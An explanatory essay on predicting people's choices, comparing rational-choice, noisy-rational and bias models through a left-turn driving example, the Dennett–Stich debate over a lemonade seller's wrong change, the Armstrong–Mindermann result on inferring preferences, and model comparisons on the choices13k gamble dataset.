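# Predicting Other People: Assuming Rational Choice or Modelling Systematic Error, and What Each Costs

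## Two ways to predict what another person will do, and how to count the cost of being wrong

Economists, psychologists, roboticists and game theorists all need to predict what people will do, and they have two main ways to do it. They can assume that people will choose whatever best serves their own goals, or they can account for the mistakes people regularly make. The choice matters, for example, when a car is waiting at a junction to turn left across the oncoming lane without a green arrow. The light for oncoming traffic has just turned yellow, and one driver is still approaching. The waiting car can go if that driver brakes, but turning will cause a crash if the driver speeds up to make the light. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) use this example in *When Humans Aren't Optimal* to ask what a self-driving car should assume about the oncoming driver, though a human waiting to turn would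 face the same question.

A rational-choice model predicts that the driver will take the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the driver values an outcome, and an action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that making the light is worth $10 to the driver in saved time, that running a red costs a $500 fine, that stopping is worth nothing, and that the light has a 5% chance of turning red too soon. The expected utility of accelerating is then 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 500 = −15.5, so the model predicts braking. If the chance of red is only 1%, the expected utility of accelerating is +4.9, and the model predicts accelerating. Nobody has to do this arithmetic for the model to hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out the relevant result, from von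 Neumann and Morgenstern (1944). If people can rank all gambles consistently, value no outcome infinitely more than another, and don't change their ranking of two gambles when the same third gamble is mixed into both, then they choose as if they were maximising expected utility.

The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), doubted that people could meet these demands, citing "a complete lack of evidence" that anyone performs such computations in choices of any complexity. He wanted a theory of sensible choice within the limits of a person's information and computing power, which he later named bounded rationality. In one of his examples, a house seller decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes a higher offer. That is reasonable if offers come one at a time and the seller must answer each before seeing the next. In chess, Simon estimated that a sequence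 of sixteen moves allows about 10²⁴ variations, and that a player who looks only for clearly won positions can manage by examining fewer than 100. So a driver with two seconds to decide may use a rule of thumb and still choose well.

A noisy-rational model keeps the idea that people pursue what they value but drops the certainty. Better actions are more likely, and every action has some chance. The usual formula makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(coefficient × value):

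P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / Σ exp(β × V(a′))

V(a) is the value of action a to the person, the sum runs over all the actions open to them, and β is the rationality coefficient. If braking is better than accelerating by one unit of value, the formula gives these predictions:

| Rationality coefficient | Driver brakes | Driver accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
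| 7 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Infinite | 100% | 0% |

With a coefficient of zero, the driver chooses at random, and with a very large one, the driver almost always takes the better action, as the rational-choice model predicts. In between, large mistakes are rarer than small ones. At a coefficient of 1, an action that is worse by one unit gets a 27% chance, and one that is worse by three units gets about 5%. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace the idea to psychologists who asked people which of two lights or sounds was stronger. People's answers followed the real difference, with some randomness when the difference was small. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, applied the idea to games, where each player errs in this way and expects the others to do the same. The formula is also linked to Simon's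 idea of choices that are good enough. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) shows that if an observer knows only that a person's choices are good enough on average, the forecast that assumes nothing further is exactly this formula, with a lower coefficient the further "good enough" falls short of the best.

A known weakness of the formula is that its predictions depend on how the modeller lists the options. If two routes, left and right, are equally good, it gives each a 50% chance. If the modeller adds two more routes nearly identical to the right-hand one, the predicted chance of going left drops to 25%. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested this on people choosing paths around an obstacle on a grid. With one path on each side, 47.5% went left. In a separate group, which had two additional similar paths on the right, 41% went left, while the formula predicted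 23%. The researchers' own model, which counts similar paths roughly as one, predicted 47.5%, and the data did not differ significantly from that. A modeller who used the original formula and split "accelerate" into three slightly different speeds would likewise inflate the predicted chance that the oncoming driver keeps going.

### Noise and bias

A bias model builds in a specific, systematic departure from rational choice. The best-known example is prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses from a reference point and weight probabilities unevenly. Suppose the oncoming driver is overconfident about beating yellow lights and treats the 5% chance of red as 1%. This driver acts on the sum that came to +4.9 and accelerates. Most drivers who share the bias will do the same, even though braking is the better choice for all of them.

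A noisy-rational model cannot reproduce a preference for the worse action, whatever its rationality coefficient. As Kwon and colleagues point out, the closest it can come is to make all actions equally likely. With any less noise than that, the best action is still the most likely one, whereas a bias can make a different action the most likely. *Human irrationality* (2021) models both by taking the calculation of a rational chooser and altering one step at a time. To produce noise, it alters the last step, where the person picks the action with the highest value. To produce biases, it alters the earlier steps that calculate those values. One simulated person shifts the probability of an outcome according to how good the outcome is, another feels losses more than gains, and another cares only about the immediate reward.

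This makes a bias model more powerful but also easier to get badly wrong, because it must have the direction of the error right. Many people overweight small risks, and a model built on that tendency would wrongly predict that the overconfident driver brakes. With a noisy-rational model and a low coefficient, the waiting car's prediction would at least be uncertain.

A robust method looks for a plan that limits the loss over many possible behaviours, rather than betting on one forecast. Simon gives a strict version, the max-min rule, which ignores probabilities. It assumes that each action will have its worst possible result and picks the action whose worst result is least bad. The worst result of turning left is a crash, so under this rule the car waits as long as anyone is coming, which could be a very long time on a busy road. In practice, planners often accept a small risk. Fisac, Bajcsy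 and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, let a small drone fly near a walking person as long as the predicted chance of a collision stays under 1%, because a drone that had to be absolutely safe might never reach its destination. Planners of security patrols also use robust methods, against attackers whose habits they can only guess at.

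### Three questions about one driver

Whether a driver is rational, whether the driver follows the rules, and whether the driver wants what the predictor supposes are separate questions, though people often confuse them. A driver who runs a red light with a badly injured passenger in the back is breaking the law but may have excellent reasons. Braking hard for a yellow light is legal, but it may be a terrible choice when a lorry is right behind.

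The predictor can also be wrong about the goal. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a robot predicts that a woman will walk straight to a known spot, but she swerves to avoid spilled coffee that isn't in the robot's model. Her path is sensible, though it looks irrational under that model. Fisac and colleagues therefore treat a low rationality coefficient as a sign that the model currently fits poorly, rather than as a fact about the person, and have the robot widen its forecast when the fit gets worse.

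A model of what drivers value can include respect for traffic rules. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality*, fitted a noisy-rational model to drone footage of left turns at two junctions in Florida. For the oncoming driver, the fitted weights were 0.40 for getting through quickly, 0.36 for safety and 0.24 for the traffic rules. The last figure is rough because the rules entered the model only as a fixed bonus for the car with right of way. Still, a driver in such a model will rationally break a rule whenever enough time or safety is at stake.

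### What a wrong forecast costs

Now give the waiting car some numbers. Waiting for the oncoming driver to pass costs 1 unit, and a collision costs 200. Turning has an expected cost of 200 times the chance that the driver fails to stop, so turning pays only if that chance is below 1 in 200, or 0.5%. One model puts the chance at 0.1% and another at 2%. Both agree that the driver will almost certainly stop. In the table above, coefficients of about 7 and 4 give these two forecasts. But they lead to opposite decisions, with these expected costs:

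| | True chance 0.1% | True chance 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | 0.2 | 4 |
| Wait | 1 | 1 |

Trusting the 0.1% model when the truth is 2% wastes 3 units, while the opposite mistake wastes 0.8. If the driver of the waiting car can't tell which model is right, waiting is better if the 2% model has more than about a one-in-five chance of being right.

The loss from a forecasting error depends on whether the error moves the forecast across the 0.5% line, above which the car waits, and on how far beyond the line the true chance lies. The size of the error is a poor guide to that loss. A model that puts the chance at 30% when it is really 2% is far off, but this causes no loss because the car waits in either case. If the model instead puts the chance at 0.4% when it is really 0.6%, the small error causes the wrong decision, though the loss is also small because the true chance is just above the line.

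Tests of driving software show the same gap between accuracy and results. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, connected several motion predictors to two planners and ran them through 50 simulated traffic scenes. The predictor that led to the best driving ranked fifth in accuracy. They also gave the planners perfect foresight of how every other road user would move. The simpler planner, which uses only the most likely forecast, still collided in 12% of scenes. The other, a robust method that prepares for several possible behaviours, collided in 2%. The exact rates mean little, because the difference is six scenes against one and the other cars replayed recorded movements, so they couldn't swerve or brake to avoid a collision. But perfect prediction did not guarantee a good decision. Offline scores can be informative if they measure the right thing. *Do Open-Loop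 Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that average distance from the true path has shown no reliable link to driving performance, while a combined score that includes safety and progress tracked it closely (a rank correlation of 0.90) across the eight systems with complete data.

The most obvious results of wrong predictions are harm and lost time, and less of one doesn't always mean more of the other. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), an open-source driving system called Autoware.Universe made 273 simulated left turns across traffic. It collided in seven of them, and the testers classed 92% of the others as "Ultra-Conservative". Lian and colleagues found that a fitted noisy-rational model saved time without clearly reducing collisions. In 1,000 simulated left turns, pairs of cars took 9.11 seconds on average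 when both drove by this model, against 10.20 seconds when both assumed perfect rationality. There were 19 collisions with the fitted model and 23 with perfect rationality, a difference that chance could easily produce, and the unfitted version of the noisy-rational model had only 15.

Estimating how often drivers fail to stop takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of them fail to stop, someone would have to watch about 600 drivers in similar situations and see every one stop. A model that separates drivers by speed, weather or distance from the junction needs that many for each group. A rational-choice model can work with much less, which is an advantage when data are scarce. Predictable caution can also be exploited, because if other drivers learn that a certain kind of car always waits when they speed up, some of them will speed up.

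The last consequence of using the wrong model is a mistaken inference about what people want, which is easy to miss because it doesn't cause a crash. Many people use models of choice in reverse, to work out from behaviour what someone wants. Suppose most drivers accelerate at a yellow light when doing so carries a 5% chance of a $500 fine. If the drivers are rational, making the light must be worth at least $26 to them. If they are overconfident in the way described earlier, it may be worth only $10. Switching to a noisy-rational model doesn't fix the mistake, because under that model the most common choice is always the one people value most, whatever the coefficient.

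The same difficulty comes up when companies train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the standard method uses the noisy-rational formula with one fixed coefficient for everyone's overall noisiness, so the training can mistake a shared bias for a goal. The paper proposes changing the coefficient so that less reliable judgments count for less. Some support comes from *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), which found that fitting the coefficient to the person helped a robot infer their goals, for many systematic biases as well as for random error. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that accurate inference will need richer models of bounded rationality than this. The yellow-light case suggests why, because a lower coefficient makes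 the observer less sure of the $26 but gives no reason to lower the figure to $10.

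## The lemonade seller's wrong change: whether explaining people requires assuming they are rational

An observer can't infer a driver's goals from a choice at a yellow light without assuming something about how the driver reasons. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about how much the observer must assume. Some hold that explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires requires treating the person as rational. If they are right, even a bias model has to build on a rational-choice model.

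The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a view of this kind in *Intentional Systems* (1971), using the example of someone playing chess against a computer. The physics of the computer's circuits and the details of its program are far too complicated for the player to use in predicting its next move. It is more practical to work out the best move, given the rules, the aim of winning and the position on the board, and expect the computer to make it. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance, and thought that people take it towards each other all the time.

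In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a predictor who treats someone as a rational agent, works out what that person ought to believe and want, and expects them to act accordingly. The rational-choice model takes goals and beliefs as given, but Dennett's predictor fills them in by assuming that people believe the relevant truths they have had a chance to learn, and that they want such things as food, comfort and survival. In one of his examples, a woman on the phone learns that the caller is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour, and she asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. To make the same prediction from physics, an observer would have to calculate every turn of the car and every touch of the brakes.

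Dennett didn't think that people are perfectly rational, but his predictor starts from that assumption and "revises downward as circumstances dictate". In *Intentional Systems* he claimed that when a prediction fails, people first suppose that the person didn't hear, doesn't know English or cares more about something else, and only later question the person's rationality. He also argued that they have to start by assuming rationality. If an observer credits someone with several beliefs but doesn't assume that this person also believes what follows from them, the observer can't rule out that the person will do something "utterly stupid", and so can't predict anything.

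### The boy at the lemonade stand

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, the philosopher Stephen Stich (2011) objected that people don't try to explain behaviour as rational before they consider a mistake in reasoning. He imagines buying lemonade from a neighbourhood boy who gives him two cents too little change. On Dennett's account, Stich should first ask whether the boy thinks a quarter is worth only 23 cents or wants to cheat him, since either would make the boy's behaviour rational. Instead, Stich's first thought is that the boy is "not yet very good at doing sums in his head". He adds that when an adult fails one of the hard reasoning puzzles that psychologists use, people likewise assume a mistake in reasoning and don't suspect that the person wanted the wrong answer.

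The two approaches lead to different forecasts. If the boy is a cheat, he will keep shortchanging customers whenever he thinks he can get away with it. If he is bad at subtraction, he will sometimes give too much change, make more mistakes on harder sums, and make none with customers who pay the exact amount.

Stich agreed that some errors are so strange that people do look for a hidden motive first. He compared two factory employees. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to halt an operation that ends in an explosion. His data logically imply a well-known danger sign, but seeing this requires a theorem that a mathematician proves only six months later. Otto's job is to order an evacuation when a red light flashes. He admits that he saw the light, knew the rule and was paying attention, but says it never occurred to him to give the order. Both men fail to draw a conclusion that a perfectly rational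 person would draw from what they know. Yet most people would excuse Oscar and suspect that Otto was lying. According to Stich, this is because people compare others with themselves, and they can easily imagine making Oscar's mistake but not Otto's.

Dennett had also appealed to evolution, arguing that natural selection will have equipped creatures to respond sensibly to their surroundings. Stich replied that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which aren't always true. An animal that falls ill after eating one plant may do well to treat all similar plants as poisonous, even if most of them are harmless.

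Dennett (1981), in *Making Sense of Ourselves*, answered that the boy's mistake makes sense only against a background of rationality. If the customer points it out, the boy will look surprised, apologise and hand over the two cents. People expect this because they credit him with believing that he gave the right change and wanting to be honest. Dennett thought that no set of beliefs and desires could make complete sense of the slip itself, and that at some point the explanation has to include the machinery of the boy's mind.

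The part about the apology seems right, but in the rest of the reply Dennett concedes what matters most for prediction. He had already written, in a passage that Stich quotes, that the presuppositions of intentional explanation "put prediction of lapses in principle beyond its scope". He knew that people do predict lapses, as when a chess player expects an opponent to forget about a knight once the queen has moved, but he put such predictions down to rough generalisations about human weakness. A bias model is a more careful version of those generalisations. Parents who want to know how often the lemonade stand will give the wrong change need to know how well children of that age subtract, and they can't find this out by asking what the boy ought to do. Their forecast will be the same whether a philosopher counts this knowledge as psychology or as part of the intentional stance.

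A weaker version of Dennett's position still holds. An observer has to assume enough rationality to say what the boy was trying to do, because giving the wrong change was a mistake only if he was trying to give the right change.

### How much rationality to assume

Other philosophers tried to say how much rationality is enough. In essays from the 1970s, Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. The interpreter has to work out what the words mean and what the speaker believes, and neither can be settled without the other. If the speaker utters a certain word whenever it rains, the word may mean "rain", or it may mean "sunshine" and the speaker is always wrong about the weather. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter should prefer readings that make the speaker mostly right and mostly consistent. He thought that without a large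 background of agreement, an interpreter couldn't identify any belief as mistaken. To say that the boy got the change wrong, a customer must assume he knows that a quarter is money, that the lemonade costs less than a quarter and that the customer should get the difference back. The principle therefore allows for the boy's mistake but gives no reason to expect it.

Richard Grandy objected in 1973 that charity can also produce absurd readings. In his example, Paul sees a man drinking water from a martini glass and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The water drinker isn't a philosopher, but the only person drinking a martini, who is out of sight in the garden, happens to be one. If interpreters should make as many of Paul's statements true as possible, they should take him to mean the man in the garden, whom he has never seen. Grandy thought it obvious that Paul means the man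 in front of him and is wrong, as anyone else in his position would have been. He instead proposed a principle of humanity, under which interpreters assume that other people's beliefs and desires are connected to each other and to the world much as the interpreters' own are. Stich's proposal that people measure others "not against an idealized standard but against ourselves" is very close to this.

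The principle of humanity is more useful for prediction, because it helps an observer predict where others will make mistakes. An observer who remembers learning to subtract knows which sums will give the boy trouble. The principle works less well when the other person is very different from the observer. Stich accepted this, and used it to explain why people struggle to understand anyone who reasons very differently from them. Observers may also overlook errors in others that they make themselves. Someone overconfident about beating yellow lights is unlikely to notice the same overconfidence in another driver.

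Christopher Cherniak, in *Minimal Rationality* (1986), asked how little rationality a person could have while still counting as having beliefs. No one can be expected to be perfectly consistent. Checking 138 unrelated beliefs for contradictions with a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false, would take 2¹³⁸ lines, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. A computer that checked a trillion lines a second would need about 10²² years. Cherniak required only that people draw some of the useful conclusions that follow from their beliefs and remove some of the contradictions. This answers Dennett's worry that prediction would be impossible without an assumption of rationality, since a person who draws most of the easy conclusions will rarely do something utterly stupid. The boy easily meets this standard, but a customer can't use it to predict which mistakes he will make. Cherniak recognised that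 this requires a separate theory of which inferences people find easy.

These views all concern what an interpreter should or must assume. It takes experiments to find out whether people actually see each other as more rational than they are.

### The same behaviour from opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer can't avoid making assumptions about a person's rationality just by watching them for longer. They divide a person into a reward function, which gives the value the person places on each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality, noise and bias. An observer sees only the behaviour. Even an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation can't work out the reward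 function, because every possible reward function fits when paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward function.

The lemonade stand gives a small example. Suppose a glass costs 10 cents and the boy always gives 13 cents change from a quarter, when he should give 15. If those are his only two options, each of these explanations fits what he does:

| What the boy wants | How he chooses | Value of giving 13 cents | Value of giving 15 cents |
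|---|---|---|---|
| To keep the extra 2 cents | Takes the best option | 1 | 0 |
| The customer to have the 2 cents | Takes the worst option | −1 | 0 |
| Nothing | Always gives 13 cents | 0 | 0 |
| The customer to have the 2 cents | Tries to take the best option, but miscounts | −1 | 0 |

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simplicity doesn't help an observer reject the explanation that the boy deliberately takes the worst option, even though it seems far-fetched. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The program for the perverse boy is the program for the cheat with two minus signs added, one to the goal and one to the method of choosing, so it is almost as short. The same change can be made to any explanation of anyone's behaviour, including the correct one.

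The explanation that the boy wants nothing does even better by this measure. The program only has to list his behaviour and add a goal of zero. No explanation can be much shorter, because every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. Two other trivial explanations are equally short. One is that he wants to do exactly what he does, and the other is that he wants to avoid exactly what he does and always takes the worst option.

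For a real person, the explanation that most people would accept is probably much longer, since it has to spell out the person's biases. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A complete account would have to give the size of the effect for each person and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They have no proof that the sensible explanation is always longer, and they present the claim as a conjecture. The lengths also depend on the programming language, and someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. The result about opposite goals is more secure, because it only requires a language in which a minus sign adds little length.

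Dennett had already considered one of the trivial explanations in *True Believers*, where he imagines a lectern that wants above all to stay where it is, and so behaves perfectly rationally by standing still. He rejects this explanation because it adds no predictive power, since we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its desires to fit. That is a good objection, and it also counts against the explanation that the boy wants nothing. It doesn't count against the explanation that he is perverse, which predicts his behaviour as well as the explanation that he is a cheat. Dennett also thought that, for creatures as complex as humans, the possibility of radically different but equally good interpretations was "practically negligible". He may well be right about interpretations that make the person roughly rational. But each of those has an opposite that fits equally well, and only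 the assumption of rationality rules it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's goals or reasoning that can't come from behaviour alone. People evidently share some of these, because they often agree about who is being irrational. The philosophers' principles are good candidates for these shared assumptions. Charity and humanity both rule out the perverse boy, and an adult who remembers being bad at sums will also favour the explanation that the boy miscounted over the explanation that he cheated. The theorem therefore supports Dennett's view that interpretation has to start from an assumption about how people reason, but it doesn't support perfect rationality as that assumption, since "young children often get subtraction wrong" would serve at least as well.

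### When the explanations disagree

As long as nothing at the stand changes, nobody needs to choose between the explanations, since they all predict 13 cents tomorrow. They start to disagree when someone intervenes. Suppose the boy's parents offer him a bonus for giving the right change, which adds 3 to the value of giving 15 cents. Or suppose they buy a till that displays the correct amount. The table shows how much change he would then give:

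| Explanation | With the bonus | With the till |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the 2 cents and takes the best option | 15 cents | 13 cents |
| Wants to be fair and takes the worst option | 13 cents | 13 cents |
| Wants nothing and always gives 13 cents | 13 cents | 13 cents |
| Wants to be fair but miscounts | 13 cents | 15 cents |

Parents who think their son is a cheat will pay for the bonus, while those who think he can't subtract will buy the till, and either will waste their money if they are wrong.

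A rational driver and an overconfident one can also make the same choice for different reasons. The overconfident driver at the yellow light, who values making it at $10 and treats a 5% risk of running the red as 1%, accelerates when the fine is $500. So does a rational driver who values making the light at $30. If the city raises the fine to $900, the rational driver will brake and the overconfident one will still accelerate. If the city instead installs a display that shows drivers the true risk, the overconfident driver will brake and the rational one will still accelerate. A city that wants fewer people to run red lights therefore has to know which kind of driver it has.

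Experiments like the bonus and the till can rule out particular explanations, but they can't remove the ambiguity completely. If the bonus works, this counts against the idea that the boy takes the worst option only if he likes the bonus, as the table assumes. A boy who disliked it just as much, and who took the worst option, would also switch to 15 cents. In general, an explanation and its exact opposite make the same predictions in every situation, as long as both the goal and the way of choosing are reversed each time. The difference between them matters only if something changes one of the two and leaves the other alone, or if someone tries to act on the person's behalf. An assistant who wanted to give the boy what he values would let him keep the 2 cents under one explanation and give them to the customer under the other. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that,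 whatever the assistant does, the loss is at least half of the largest loss possible under some goal consistent with everything observed.

### What the wrong assumption does to an inference

The theorem shows that observers have to assume something, but not how much a wrong assumption matters. *Human irrationality* tested this with simulated people. Scoring an observer's guesses requires knowing what the subjects truly wanted, and with real people the researchers would have had to find that out using the same kind of assumption they were testing.

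The main experiment used 20 small, randomly generated decision problems, each with ten situations and two possible actions in each. Three of the situations carried a reward, and each reward could take one of four sizes, which gave 64 possible goals. An observer watched a simulated person for up to 30 steps and calculated how likely each goal was. Besides fully rational people, the researchers simulated eight departures from rationality:

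- choosing noisily, as in the noisy-rational model
- misjudging how much control one has over chance events
- being too optimistic or too pessimistic
- weighing losses differently from gains
- caring about the best single moment instead of the total
- discounting the future too steeply
- planning only a fixed number of steps ahead
- discounting the near future steeply and the distant future only a little (hyperbolic discounting)

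When the observer wrongly treated biased people as noisily rational, its conclusions could be less accurate than the probabilities it started with. In one example, a person on a small grid can plan only four steps ahead, so they walk to a nearby reward because the other is too far away to figure in their plans. The observer concludes that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one, or more. The same mistaken assumption also made inferences much worse in a simulation of a car changing lanes.

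Watching someone can make an observer worse at inferring their goal. Suppose an observer thinks a person is equally likely to prefer the near reward or the far one. Under the observer's noisy-rational model, people go to the reward they prefer 90% of the time. The person actually prefers the far reward but is short-sighted, and goes to the near one three times in a row. The observer's probability for the wrong goal rises from 50% to 99.9%. The experiments scored observers by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the true goal, so lower is better. By this measure the observer's score goes from 0.69 to 6.6, and more observations would make it worse.

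In the experiments, the observer used a fixed rationality coefficient of 10. This may help to explain why *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, which fitted the coefficient to each person, reached a more favourable conclusion about noisy-rational models. With a lower coefficient, each misleading observation does less harm. If the observer in the calculation expected people to go to their preferred reward only 55% of the time, three trips to the near reward would raise the probability it assigned to the wrong goal to 65%. The score would be about 1.04, which is still worse than making no inference but much better than 6.6.

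The observer also did much better when it knew what kind of bias the person had, even without knowing how strong it was. In many cases, it did better than it would have by assuming noisy rationality. This was true even when it got the kind somewhat wrong, confusing people who planned a fixed number of steps ahead with people who discounted the future too steeply. This is encouraging for anyone building a bias model, because psychologists often know what sort of mistake people tend to make in a situation but not how large it will be for a particular person.

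An observer with exactly the right model could learn more from biased people than from fully rational ones. This was true at some strength of every departure from rationality except the uneven weighing of losses and gains. Noise, for example, can reveal how strong a preference is. Someone who always chooses lemonade over water shows that they prefer lemonade, but not by how much. Under a noisy-rational model with a coefficient of 1, someone who chooses lemonade 73% of the time values it one unit more than water, and someone who chooses it 95% of the time values it three units more.

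The lane-changing simulation had a similar result for short-sightedness. Each simulated driver had one of four goals, which differed in how much speed mattered. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their goal, and the observer scored 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 expected from pure guessing. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake, while the others merged normally. The observer's score improved to 0.690, equivalent to giving the true goal a probability of about 50% instead of 25%. Gains like this need a precise model of the bias, though, and nobody has one for real drivers.

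### Learning people's errors from data

Researchers have therefore tried to learn people's biases and goals together. Owain Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, gave an observer a list of possible biases, including short planning horizons and hyperbolic discounting. The observer then inferred which of these biases a person had and what the person wanted, though such a method can find only the biases on its list.

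In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to do without a list by training a neural network to imitate how a person plans. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they still needed some assumption, and they tried two. In one version, the network started close to noisy rationality and then adjusted to fit the person's behaviour. In the other, it first learned from tasks where the person's goal was known, then applied what it had learned to new tasks.

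Anyone could use the second method on the lemonade seller. On a school arithmetic test, the boy presumably wants the right answers. If his answers are often two too low, the customer has good reason to think that he miscounted the change and wasn't trying to cheat. This assumes that he makes the same mistakes at the stand as he does at school, which seems likely, but the customer can't learn that from the stand alone. The neural network had only a very limited benefit over a noisy-rational model. *Human irrationality* reports that Shah and colleagues attributed this to the network, which planned less reliably than an exact calculation would have.

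*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes giving less weight to people's less reliable judgments when training language models. This also depends on an outside assumption, because developers need some way to tell which judgments are less reliable. If most people share a bias, a developer who judges reliability by agreement alone will mistake the few who don't share it for the unreliable ones.

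## Ten thousand choices between gambles: which models predict them

When someone chooses between two gambles for money, an observer can largely assume the goal, since nearly everyone prefers more money to less. The payoffs and probabilities are written down, so the observer doesn't have to guess what the person believes. Researchers can then compare models of choice by how well they predict what people pick.

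Much of this work uses choices13k, a dataset of 13,006 pairs of gambles. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) describes how the researchers drew the pairs at random from a large computer-generated set and showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. On average, about 16 people faced each pair, and each of them chose five times. This adds up to more than a million decisions, according to *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024). One of the problems, which *SimBench* (2025) gives as a sample, offers a choice between two gambling machines:

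- Machine A pays $26 with a 95% chance and loses $1 with a 5% chance.
- Machine B pays $21 with a 95% chance and $23 with a 5% chance.

People disagree about problems like this, and the same person may choose differently the next time, so a model has to predict the share of choices that go to each machine. Researchers usually score it by its squared error, the squared difference between the predicted and actual shares, averaged over all the problems. Suppose 40% of choices go to machine A. A forecast of 100% has a squared error of 0.36, while a forecast of 50% has an error of 0.01. Even a perfect model would have some error, because 16 people are a small sample. If half of all people preferred machine A, the share among 16 of them would often differ from 50% by 10 percentage points or more.

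### One gamble under two models

The simplest rational-choice model assumes that people maximise expected value. The expected value of machine A is 0.95 × 26 − 0.05 × 1 = $24.65, and that of machine B is 0.95 × 21 + 0.05 × 23 = $21.10, so the model predicts that everyone will choose machine A.

Prospect theory changes both the payoffs and the probabilities in this sum. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it in 1979, partly because of experiments like this one. They asked people to imagine receiving $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. Most took the $500. They also asked people to imagine receiving $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. This time most people gambled. Final wealth is the same in both problems, $1,500 from the safe option and either $1,000 or $2,000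 from the gamble. The problems differ only in the reference point, which is $1,000 in the first and $2,000 in the second.

In the version that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, a gain or loss of x dollars has this value:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

A $10 loss therefore hurts 2.25 times as much as a $10 gain pleases. The exponent of 0.88 makes each further dollar matter slightly less than the one before. A second formula turns a probability p into the weight that people give it:

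w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 5% chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.13, and a 95% chance gets 0.79, so people give too much weight to unlikely outcomes and too little to very likely ones.

For machine A, the $26 has a value of 17.59 and a weight of 0.793, which contributes 13.95. The possible loss has a value of −2.25 and a weight of 0.111, which subtracts 0.25, for a total of 13.70. Machine B pays at least $21, which has a value of 14.57. The 5% chance of getting $23 instead adds 0.132 × (15.79 − 14.57) = 0.16, for a total of 14.73. Prospect theory therefore gives machine B the higher value. The main reason is that the 95% chance of $26 gets a weight of only 0.79. Loss aversion matters little, since machine B would still have the higher value if the possible loss were ignored.

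Researchers usually convert these values into predicted shares of choices with the noisy-rational formula. With a rationality coefficient of 1, the difference of 1.03 gives a predicted share of 26% for machine A and 74% for machine B.

A simpler version of prospect theory weights every outcome separately. It gives machine B a value of 0.793 × 14.57 + 0.132 × 15.79 = 13.64, which is less than the 14.57 it gives to a certain $21, even though machine B never pays less than $21. The 1992 version, cumulative prospect theory, avoids this absurdity.

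### How the models compare

A theory can predict badly because its central idea is wrong or because someone chose a poor formula for it. To separate the two, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, had neural networks learn the best formulas for each theory. For expected utility, the network could learn any curve relating dollars to utility but had to multiply each utility by its true probability. For prospect theory, the networks could also learn how people weight probabilities. A final network, with no theory, received every number in both gambles and could combine them in any way.

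They used 9,831 problems from choices13k and tested each model on problems it hadn't seen. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the gamble most people chose. The figure for expected value follows from results in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which used the same number of problems.

| Model | Majority choice predicted correctly |
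|---|---|
| Expected value | About 74% |
| Expected utility, learned formula | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory, learned formulas | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |
| Neural network with no theory | 84.8% |

The biggest improvement comes from replacing dollars with utilities, which the rational-choice model allows. Accounting for how people misjudge probabilities adds only one percentage point. But the learned utility curve treated gains and losses differently, so the expected-utility model already included part of prospect theory. Better formulas are unlikely to improve prospect theory much further. In *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026), a computer searched for short formulas that fit the same dataset. The search recovered both expected utility and prospect theory, and its version of prospect theory was right 82.4% of the time.

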